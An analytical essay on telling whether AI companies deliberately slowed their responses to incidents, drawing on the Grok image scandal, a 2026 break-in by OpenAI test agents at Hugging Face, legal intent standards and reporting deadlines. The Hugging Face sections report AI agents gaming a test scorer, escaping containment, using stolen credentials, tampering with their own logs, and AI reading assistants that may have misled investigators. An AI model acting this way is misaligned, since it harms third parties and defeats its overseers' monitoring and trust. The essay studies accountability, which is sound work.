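# Was the slow response deliberate? Judging AI developers' intentions from what they do after an incident

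## What it means to call a slow response deliberate

When people use an AI system to harm others, or the system causes harm without being asked to, the developer needs time to notice, decide what to do and fix the fault. If this takes long, critics often say the delay was deliberate. That is a claim about the developer's state of mind, which outsiders can seldom observe. They have dates, public statements, download figures and occasionally a leak. The claim is usually unclear, and until it is clarified, none of this evidence can count for or against it.

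Around New Year 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were asking Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. xAI said nothing for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). X's safety account gave its first official response on 3 January, after nearly a week of backlash, and blamed the users, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Critics read the slowness as a choice. Prospect's *The misogynist world of Grok* (2026) called the harm "the direct consequence of decision-making".

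CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* shows that the apparent evidence against this, an admission of ordinary failure, came from the chatbot and not from xAI. Replying to a user, Grok wrote of "lapses in safeguards" that the company was "urgently fixing". When CBS asked xAI itself, the company replied, "Legacy Media Lies". Text that a chatbot generates on request is poor evidence of what anyone at the company knew or was doing.

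The critics also agreed with one another less than it seemed. McGlynn (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok must stop facilitating abuse*, argued that even the most basic risk assessment would have revealed the danger, a charge of carelessness. Mary Anne Franks, who heads a group that supports victims of sexual cybercrime, told Hunter, in *X users tell Grok to undress women and girls in photos*, that the response suggested a company with no fear of the law, which is closer to indifference. Eddie Perez, a former Twitter director, told Hunter that matters had gone beyond "errors of omission" to "actively enabling harm-making tools". Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, wrote that "the system's purpose seems clear". Each charge could be true while the others were false, and each needs different evidence.

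### Five explanations for one delay

Suppose a company sells a voice-cloning tool. On 1 March fraudsters start using it to imitate people's grandchildren on the phone and ask for money. On 22 March the company blocks the practice. Outsiders see a three-week delay, which they could explain in five ways.

1. The company did not know. Victims wrote to a support inbox that nobody read until 20 March, and the engineers then needed two days.
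2. The company knew and could not act faster. The safety lead saw a report on 2 March, but every filter the team built either missed the fraudsters or cut off patients who had lost their own voices. A usable filter took until the 22nd.
3. The company made a knowing trade-off: it was aware of the harm and ranked the repair below another aim, without wanting the harm or the delay. The chief executive read the report on 2 March and kept the engineers on a product launch until the 19th.
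4. The company was wilfully blind: it suspected a harmful fact and took steps not to confirm it. On 2 March an analyst proposed searching the logs for scam scripts. The manager had a fair idea of what the search would turn up and cancelled it, and the company acted only when a newspaper called on the 20th.
5. The company delayed deliberately, meaning that it waited in order to gain something by the wait. The fix was ready on 5 March. The chief executive held it back because the fraudsters' accounts swelled the user numbers in an investor report, which closed on the 21st.

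The knowing trade-off and the deliberate delay are the hardest to tell apart. In both, somebody knew, could have acted sooner and chose not to, so in everyday speech both are "deliberate". One way to separate them is to imagine handing the chief executive a finished fix on 2 March, free of charge. An executive who was busy with a launch would accept it. An executive who wanted better user numbers for the investor report would hold it back, because the waiting produces those numbers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe on the underlying point, that people cannot disown the means they take to their chosen end. The delay is such a means for the second executive, but for the first it is a side effect of running the launch.

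This changes what would help, even if it doesn't make the trade-off much more forgivable. More engineers would have shortened the delay in the launch story but not in the investor story.

The difference between being unable to act faster and making a trade-off can also be hard to see. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers, Cuevas and Craig, in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, that effective safeguards are really difficult to build because users find ways round them even when a platform acts in good faith. She added that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems. Her point applies to filters but not to switching a feature off, which the voice-cloning company could presumably have done on 2 March too. If so, "we could not act faster" means "we could not act faster without hurting our honest customers", which is a trade-off,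 perhaps a perfectly defensible one.

Different parts of a single delay may also have different explanations. The company might have known nothing until 5 March, struggled with filters for a week, and then neglected the problem because of the launch. Anyone making an accusation therefore has to specify which period it covers.

### Three claims that people run together

"They did it on purpose" can mean that the company intended the harm, that it intended the delay, or that it exploited the incident afterwards. Intending the harm concerns what the company wanted when it designed and released the product, while intending the delay concerns what it wanted once it had noticed the trouble. Exploiting the incident means using it to advantage without having caused or prolonged it. If the voice-cloning company launches a paid "verified caller" service in April, that may be in poor taste, but it is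 very weak evidence of what the company intended in March.

None of the three implies another. The executive who held back the fix wanted high user numbers and would have been just as happy if the fraudsters had paid their fees without robbing anyone.

Coverage of Grok blurred these claims. Knobloch's *Media report* summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and the accounts of half a dozen former employees. It opens with the possibility that xAI had the deepfakes made intentionally, to make X more interesting. It then reports that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities, that xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when competitors had several dozen, and that Musk was pushing to make Grok more popular. If the former employees are right, people in charge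 knew of a risk and ranked it below growth. This evidence is serious and fits a knowing trade-off very well, but it does not show that anybody wanted women undressed, or that anybody in January held back a fix.

Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* quotes Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. He said Musk was hyping the product when the world could already see how it was being used, and was "ginning up" controversy and engagement. He also said that platforms "profit from this outrage" and that "It's not about Musk personally", since the problem is the incentives. The remark about ginning up is a claim about Musk's aims, but the one about incentives could be true even if nobody at the company had such an aim.

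### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Lawyers have had to keep these states of mind apart for a long time, and their definitions are useful well outside a courtroom. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, sets out four. Put plainly, and applied to a harmful result:

- Intent (the Code's word is "purposely"): bringing about the result is the person's conscious aim.
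- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not they want it.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a serious and unjustified risk of it.
- Negligence: the person fails to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not they noticed the risk. The Code, being a criminal code, adds that the failure must be a gross one.

McGlynn's argument about the missing risk assessment can succeed without internal documents because negligence, unlike recklessness, doesn't require that anybody saw the risk.

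The Code applies these states separately to each element of an offence, and doing the same for delay resolves much of the argument about it. The executive with the investor report intends the delay. The executive also knows that there will be further victims, but does not intend them to be harmed. Calling the response simply "deliberate" or "not deliberate" would leave out this difference.

Wilful blindness is close to knowledge. According to the summary on FindLaw, the US Supreme Court set two requirements for it in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011): the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court considered this a higher standard than recklessness or negligence. An unread inbox does not meet it unless somebody left it unread for fear of what was in it. Perez spoke to Hunter of "turning a blind eye", but also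 of people "laughing about it", which they could do only if they knew about it. If he is right, they had knowledge rather than wilful blindness.

Under the Code, proof of a more serious state of mind also satisfies a requirement for a less serious one, so an allegation of negligence still holds if worse facts emerge later. A critic who alleges purpose but can show only carelessness has not proved the claim. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator whose pictures users had submitted to Grok, called one of xAI's measures "a money grab" in the press. Landers and her colleagues reported that the lawsuit she filed a few days later alleged negligence.

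A slow response is mostly a failure to act, and under the Code, failing to act brings criminal liability only where the law defining the offence says so or some other law imposes a duty to act. McGlynn explains that Britain's Online Safety Act imposes such a duty on platforms, requiring them to assess risks and to take illegal material down swiftly. Where no duty exists, a company may have waited deliberately without breaking any law.

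### Why gain and ability do not establish intent

Two arguments do most of the work in public accusations. The company profited, and the company could have acted.

Grok's daily downloads rose 54 percent from one Friday to the following Monday, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia that Hunter cites. When xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, the British prime minister's spokesperson said that the change turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

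But the voice-cloning company's user numbers go up in all five stories, including the one in which nobody had read the inbox. A gain is evidence of intent only if somebody expected it and it influenced the decision. It is also easy to overlook the losses. Within about two weeks, Grok had brought its owner bans in three countries and investigations in several more. The paywall is ambiguous too. It took the feature away from the vast majority of users and left the rest with payment details on file, which in theory makes abusers easier to trace. St. Clair herself gave Nolan two separate motives for it, money and the expectation of police inquiries. A gain does show that a motive was available, and if a company had nothing to gain by waiting, the charge of deliberate delay fails.

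Salvaggio's essay contains the most developed version of the argument from ability. He lists the points at which a developer controls what an image generator produces: the training data, the standing instructions, the silent rewriting of users' requests and the checks on finished images. Grok was already labelling some images as unsafe for work, so xAI had a detector and chose to flag images it might have blocked. This is good evidence that xAI could have done more. Salvaggio goes further under the heading "The purpose of an AI system is what it does", where he infers the purpose from the fact that Grok "could easily refuse".

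The slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) comes from the management theorist Stafford Beer. The blogger Scott Alexander has attacked it on Astral Codex Ten, on the grounds that systems fail and have side effects. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients does not aim to cure only two-thirds, and nobody runs New York's buses for their carbon emissions. The best reply came from a reader quoted in Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, who argued that whoever keeps a system going once its results are known has tacitly accepted those results. This is a fair answer to the defence that they did not know, but accepting a result in exchange for something else is a knowing trade-off. The reply also applies only once some time has passed, since leaving a known fault in place for six months is much stronger evidence of acceptance than leaving it for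 six days.

So proof that the company could have acted faster would rule out only one of the five explanations, inability. Carelessness, trade-off, wilful blindness and deliberate delay would all remain possible. Assuming incompetence instead of intent is no safer. "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity" is a popular maxim, but Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon's Razor*, examined two strategies for showing that it is good advice and found important questions still unsettled.

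### Misuse, and systems that act unasked

The Grok affair was mainly a misuse incident, one in which people use an AI system to cause harm. Musk relied on this in a mid-January post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it*, when he wrote that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and acts only on users' requests. In other incidents, the system acts harmfully without being asked. The same product can cause both kinds of incident. In August 2025, a journalist testing xAI's video generator said that it had produced unrequested nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift, according to CBS News.

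Hilbert describes a much larger case of an AI acting without being asked. An operator was testing an AI agent on cybersecurity tasks with the safety controls off. To score better on the test, the agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems. The campaign lasted four and a half days and included about 17,600 recovered actions. Hilbert does not name the companies, but the description fits the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

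The developer's motive matters in both kinds of incident, because the developer is responsible for the time between noticing the harm and fixing it. X's safety account took roughly the line that in a misuse incident the guilt lies with the users, but their guilt explains how the harm began, not why it continued after the company had noticed. Saying that the model did something nobody predicted doesn't explain the delay either. Hilbert's scheme for sharing out responsibility includes a duty to watch for harm and correct it after release, and it grades each party from purpose down to negligence. He also observes that hardly anyone ever intends the harmful output, which is another reason to distinguish intending the harm from intending the delay.

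The two kinds of incident are likely to differ in when a suspicious delay occurs. Grok's images were public, so there was little to conceal, and the argument is about the slow fix. When an agent breaks into a computer system, the developer may be the only party that knows, so the delay to examine is the one before the developer told anyone.

### The steps of the assessment

A charge of deliberate delay can be tested in this order.

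1. Fix the allegation: harm, delay or later exploitation, which of the five explanations, and over which days.
2. Rebuild the timeline, with separate dates for when the harm began and when the company noticed it, decided, repaired the fault and told others.
3. Compare the delay with a fair standard, such as a legal deadline or the time that similar repairs have taken elsewhere.
4. Find out how often companies in comparable cases turned out to have delayed on purpose.
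5. Weigh each piece of evidence by how much more probable it is under one explanation than under its rivals.
6. Decide whose knowledge and aims count as the company's own.
7. Set the standard of proof by what the finding is for. A newspaper column can rest on less than a fine, and a fine on less than a criminal conviction.

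## Establishing when the company knew and what it did

A timeline divides the company's response time into four lags, which a complaint that it "took three weeks" combines into one total. The five explanations for a slow response tend to apply to different lags.

- Detection lag is the time from the harm to the company's noticing it. A long one suggests ignorance, or wilful blindness if somebody took steps not to look. Nobody can hold out for a gain from a problem they haven't noticed, so deliberate delay has no place here.
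- Decision lag runs from noticing to deciding what to do. Most trade-offs happen here, and some deliberate delays. The evidence is internal: messages, meeting notes, the name of the person who said no.
- Remedy lag runs from deciding to an effective fix. A long one suggests inability, though it also fits a company that gave the job to one engineer, or one that finished the fix and held it back.
- Disclosure lag runs from noticing to telling those affected or the public, so it overlaps with the decision and remedy lags. Concealment would lengthen it, but so would a wish to get the facts straight before announcing them.

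The response takes three weeks in both versions of the voice-cloning story. In the unread-inbox version, detection takes nineteen days and the rest takes two. In the investor-report version, the fix is ready on 5 March and then nothing happens for seventeen days.

The date the company noticed the problem needs more care than the other dates. A monitoring tool raises an alert, an engineer reads it, somebody works out what it means, and somebody with the authority to stop things hears about it. In a large company these steps can happen weeks apart and in different departments. Critics will say the company "knew" from the earliest step and its lawyers will prefer the latest, so a timeline should date each step.

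Each entry also needs to record who knew, how outsiders know this, and whether the source benefits from being believed. A company has a stake in how its conduct is seen, so its own account is weaker evidence when it excuses the company than when it embarrasses it. Embarrassing admissions are strong evidence because companies seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves. If a date is missing, the entry should read "unknown", because it is tempting to fill the gap with whichever date suits the argument.

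### OpenAI and Hugging Face, day by day

The hundreds of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on two OpenAI models and were mainly trying to learn how to cheat on a test of their hacking ability.

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side comes from its technical report of 26 August, which ends with a list of events timed to the minute. Hugging Face, the victim, wrote its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew who had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covers a talk by OpenAI researchers at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The outside check is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the table, "message board" means a shared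 software store at OpenAI where the agents left one another notes.

| Date (2026, UTC) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | Source and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An unnamed internal team | OpenAI, against its interest |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test and the message board, and let the test run on | Responders and on-call staff | OpenAI, against its interest |
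| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocks out the software store. Staff find that agents have taken control of it, shut it down and rebuild it | Incident responders and their leaders, though the leaders missed the significance of the message board | OpenAI, partly excusing itself; Axios, relaying OpenAI staff |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI; METR confirm the new message board but did not examine what staff knew |
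| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off | Nobody, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI; METR for what the agents did |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, says it has told law enforcement and does not know which model the attacker used | OpenAI learns of the attack but not of its own part | Hugging Face, the victim |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | As above | OpenAI |
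| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 reports odd activity on OpenAI's own network. At 17:37 staff begin stopping the test | Security staff, who do not yet connect it with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, call Hugging Face and make the connection | The response team | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone | OpenAI's public statement |
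| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Everyone | The reports themselves |

The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 on 11 July. The alert came a little over eight days later, and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible came after about nine. Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public the day after that. So nearly all of the delay in July was the time it took to detect the incident.

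Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts the ten days from the attack. That is about how long Hugging Face went without being told. But if OpenAI's dates are correct, it knew for less than a day before telling Hugging Face, not for the ten days that the title suggests.

The end of the response is harder to date than the start. OpenAI started stopping the test on 19 July and had blocked it entirely by the 20th. By the 23rd, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the main model's family. They stopped all training and use of the main model on the 25th, and on the 29th they shut down one more version from the same family that they had since found. The remedy lag could therefore end anywhere from the 19th to the 29th, depending on how short or long someone wants it to be. Even the five and a half hours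 before staff began to stop the test mattered, because in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's own systems.

Accounts also differ on the start date. The campaign lasted four and a half days according to Hilbert, but two and a half according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, though both evidently describe the same actions. The longer count probably begins on 9 July, when agents were already breaking out, and the shorter on 11 July, when they got into Hugging Face.

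There is good evidence that OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters in July that the company noticed only after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Those sources were anonymous, but OpenAI's later account agrees with them, even though it reflects poorly on the company.

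OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that it did not at first know it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from the video of the Black Hat talk. OpenAI first asked Hugging Face whether it was one of the victims. Then it asked for help in cancelling some stolen Hugging Face passwords, heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. A company that knew it was the culprit would have had little reason to draw attention to itself. The break-in could have been a marketing stunt only if somebody at OpenAI knew about it by 13 July, and the timeline contains no evidence that anyone did.

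### The date of the first warning moved backwards

OpenAI could have been unaware of the break-in and still have known about the danger. Each account it gave made it look more likely that the company had known about the danger.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but gave no date. The sentence is true of the alert on OpenAI's own network, but it comes directly after a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had caught that attack itself. Two weeks later, it emerged at Black Hat that the agents had already caused an outage on 4 July, and that OpenAI had repaired the damage and, as Axios reported, believed it had fixed the problem. The report of 26 August then added the alert of 27 June and the sighting in late May. The first known warning was now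 dated to more than six weeks before the break-in, rather than to an unspecified day in July.

OpenAI may have been releasing bad news in instalments, or it may still have been finding things out. METR's staff, who were on site for part of the investigation, write that OpenAI's understanding was changing as they worked. Early statements can be wrong without anybody lying. On 21 July OpenAI also said that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions, and METR later found that they were mostly trying to find out how the scoring worked. But nobody needed forensic work to discover the decision of 27 June. The staff who made it knew about it all along, although the people drafting the July statement may not have asked them.

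The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI "knew in late May that models in testing were exploiting a flaw". OpenAI's own wording is narrower. It says that an internal team observed an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access", but it does not name the team or say whom the team told. If the team filed a note that nobody read, the company noticed in late May only in the sense that some of its employees did. If the team told a manager who decided that the training run mattered more, the company made a knowing trade-off. What OpenAI knew is also at issue in lawsuits. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit's lawsuit argues OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, and Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026)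 reports that California's suit alleges the company "knowingly" tested without adequate safeguards.

The entry for 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, is the most awkward one for OpenAI. The detection worked. A tool raised an alert, and people investigated and correctly traced it to agents that were using the message board and moving around the network. There was hardly any decision lag either, but the on-call staff made the wrong decision and advised that the test did not have to stop.

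OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, which we would need to tell the explanations apart. They may have thought the agents were safely contained, which would be a misjudgement. Somebody may have pointed out that stopping would waste an expensive test run, which would make continuing a trade-off. Because the test measured hacking ability, they may also have thought that agents behaving strangely meant it was working as intended.

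OpenAI writes that during the response of 5 and 6 July, the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet a group of responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The leaders therefore repaired the weakness they knew about and let testing resume on the 7th. Just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents were back on the internet.

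The excuse is convenient because it implies that only junior staff knew. It is also quite believable in a large organisation. Messages and incident tickets from those eight days would show whether it is true, but OpenAI has not published them.

For some entries the answer is still "unknown". On 26 May, agents in an unrelated piece of research created a repository on Hugging Face using users' login tokens that someone had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. It describes the episode in its August report but does not say when it found out, so the disclosure lag could be anything from a few days to three months.

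OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The blog post's wording is stronger because it comes close to admitting carelessness, while the report's wording concerns only whether an earlier response was possible.

### Which monitoring was not running

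The agents did not escape notice by hiding from people. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, but METR found that the reasoning they wrote down was always about fooling the automated scorer, never humans. They often stated outright what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, which it called "arguably unauthorized".

OpenAI uses software to read this kind of written reasoning and flag trouble, which is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Before July it covered many of the company's large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI's blog post says "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The tools that did run monitored network activity, and they raised the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI lists no alerts between 5 and 19 July, when the whole attack on Hugging Face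 took place, and even the 19 July alert was about OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been 10 July at the latest, about nine days before the actual alert.

This estimate needs some caution because it comes from OpenAI and describes the system deployed since the incident, when the company knew what to look for. The monitors it had in early July might have done worse. Staff who receive an alert also may not stop the activity. On 27 June they received one, understood a good part of it and let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts too, and responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

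OpenAI had deliberately disabled other protections, the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, which can raise an alarm without limiting the model. OpenAI's explanation is that its monitoring had historically focused on coding work, not research workloads like this one.

If nobody had thought about the gap, this was negligence at worst. If somebody knew about both the gap and what the internal team had seen in May, it begins to look like recklessness. No evidence of wilful blindness has appeared.

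### What the outside investigators could check

An independent investigation ought to remove the need to rely on OpenAI's word. METR conducted a serious one, but it addressed a different question.

Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

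The outside investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but says that nearly all of the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The alert of 27 June therefore fell within the period METR gives, but the seven questions did not cover it.

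The investigators also could not read most of their material themselves, because a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. They gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. By METR's account, these assistants overlooked a large amount of data in one case, made up differences between two datasets in another, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately. Most of the transcripts were also missing small pieces, and about 7 percent contained faked entries, which were apparently just experiments by the agents.

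Several facts bear on METR's independence. It took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, though METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. METR also says in a footnote that it needs good relations with AI companies, that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing. It still stands by its conclusions.

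The best objection to the investigation comes from METR's own proposals for inquiries into such incidents, which it had set out in late July. According to The Decoder's summary, a proper inquiry should let outsiders run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for its causes, which could take weeks or months. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not run the main model, and the causes in training were out of scope. METR could reply that the same proposals allow for narrower first inquiries that establish basic facts quickly. That is fair as long as nobody mistakes the narrow inquiry for the full one.

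These limits are a reason to be somewhat less confident about the details of the agents' behaviour. They matter more for the company's state of mind, on which METR provides almost no evidence because it did not ask. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was not part of its job. Hugging Face and Reuters' sources provide some outside support for the claim that OpenAI was unaware of the break-in. But OpenAI is the only source on who saw what in May and June, and why they let the test continue.

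State governments may be able to change that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. The states have interests too, and their statements need the same checking. For example, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says 15 states are demanding answers about an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July, but the main model in the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never released.

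### Tumbler Ridge: noticed, considered, not reported

OpenAI had already faced a dispute that was mainly about what it did after detecting a problem. On 10 February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

The Wall Street Journal first reported later in February that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged conversations about gun violence. According to the newspaper, about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral but said the account had not met its threshold at the time, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company contacted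 the police after the attack.

OpenAI noticed the first account about eight months before anybody was hurt, so there was no detection lag for that account. There was little remedy lag either, if the remedy was to ban it. That leaves the decision not to tell the police, which OpenAI made in June. There is no sign that anyone reconsidered it before February, so the eight-month delay that commentators describe was not time OpenAI spent deciding.

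OpenAI later told the Canadian government that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban, and that it discovered this only after the police made the shooter's name public. The second account makes the ban a weaker remedy, but it doesn't change what the company knew in June.

OpenAI could easily have called the police, and its staff already had the conversations, so neither inability nor ignorance explains why it didn't. But reporting people for what they type into a chatbot does harm, mostly to users, because it will send the police to the homes of novelists, teenagers showing off and people in distress. OpenAI said that it had to weigh such harms against the risk of violence. The decision was therefore a trade-off of some kind, and possibly a reasonable one given what was known in June 2025. Deliberate delay seems unlikely, because it is hard to see what OpenAI could have gained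 by waiting.

OpenAI has since changed its rules and says that it would have reported the account under the new ones. This is an admission about the old threshold, but it doesn't show anyone's motives in June. Judging those would require the exact wording of the old threshold, a record of how the company had applied it to similar accounts, and the reasons the leaders gave to the employees who wanted to report the account.

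## Deciding whether the response was slow

OpenAI took about eight days to notice the July break-in, and less than a day to tell Hugging Face once it had made the connection. Whether either time was slow depends on what it is compared with. Critics who call a response slow often don't say what they are comparing it with, or they compare it with how fast they wanted the company to move. Four standards are better: legal deadlines, the company's own published commitments, how fast its peers responded to similar events, and how fast the company responded to other problems.

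A missed legal deadline shows that the company failed in a duty, whatever its reasons. A broken commitment shows that it fell short of what it had thought achievable before it had anything to excuse. Peers' response times show what was feasible for a firm with similar staff and tools.

A company's own past responses are usually the best evidence of whether it chose to be slow, because the staff and tools are the same. Suppose the voice-cloning company once took two days to block a trick customers were using to avoid its fees. Inability would then be a less likely explanation for the three weeks it took on the grandparent scam, although the fee trick may have been easier to block.

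### Legal deadlines

The deadlines that matter most here come from six sets of rules. In the table, a "frontier" model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models |
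| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours to tell the state | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | "Critical safety incidents", from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days to tell the national authority; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident (it must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link sooner) | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems |
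| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 72 hours, where feasible, to tell the data protection authority | The organisation becomes aware of the breach | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
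| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours to remove the image | The platform receives a valid request from the victim | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes |

Some of these rules have little force yet. The RAISE Act has not taken effect. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems until at least December 2027. The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, and xAI signed the safety chapter, which contains these deadlines. The removal duty in the Take It Down Act began on 19 May 2026, so it did not apply to xAI's response to the Grok images that January.

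Every reporting deadline in the table starts when the company learns something. Only the removal deadline starts when somebody else acts. A developer that overlooks an incident for three months and reports it the day after noticing has met all the reporting deadlines. These deadlines limit disclosure lag but not detection lag, which gives a small advantage to companies that don't look very hard for incidents. New York's rule reduces this advantage, because a manager who has the facts cannot delay the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident occurred.

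### An incident with no clear deadline

None of the American reporting laws clearly covered the Hugging Face break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial loss was limited.

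The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have been deceptive and that the test was arguably not designed to elicit deception, since it measured hacking. They found the catastrophe condition the hardest to satisfy. Because all the conditions must hold, they concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report anything.

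The San Francisco broadcaster KQED went further in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, saying that the California law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is too strong, because the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit the deception itself. METR's later finding that some agents tampered with the records of their actions makes the deception condition look easier to meet than it did in July. But the catastrophe condition is as doubtful as before, so "arguably" still seems right.

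If SB 53 applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the incident, fifteen days after it made the connection on 20 July. It announced the incident publicly on 21 July. The deadline is a problem for OpenAI only if a regulator dates the discovery to the alert of 27 June. The report would then have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, although staff had found only a much smaller problem by 27 June.

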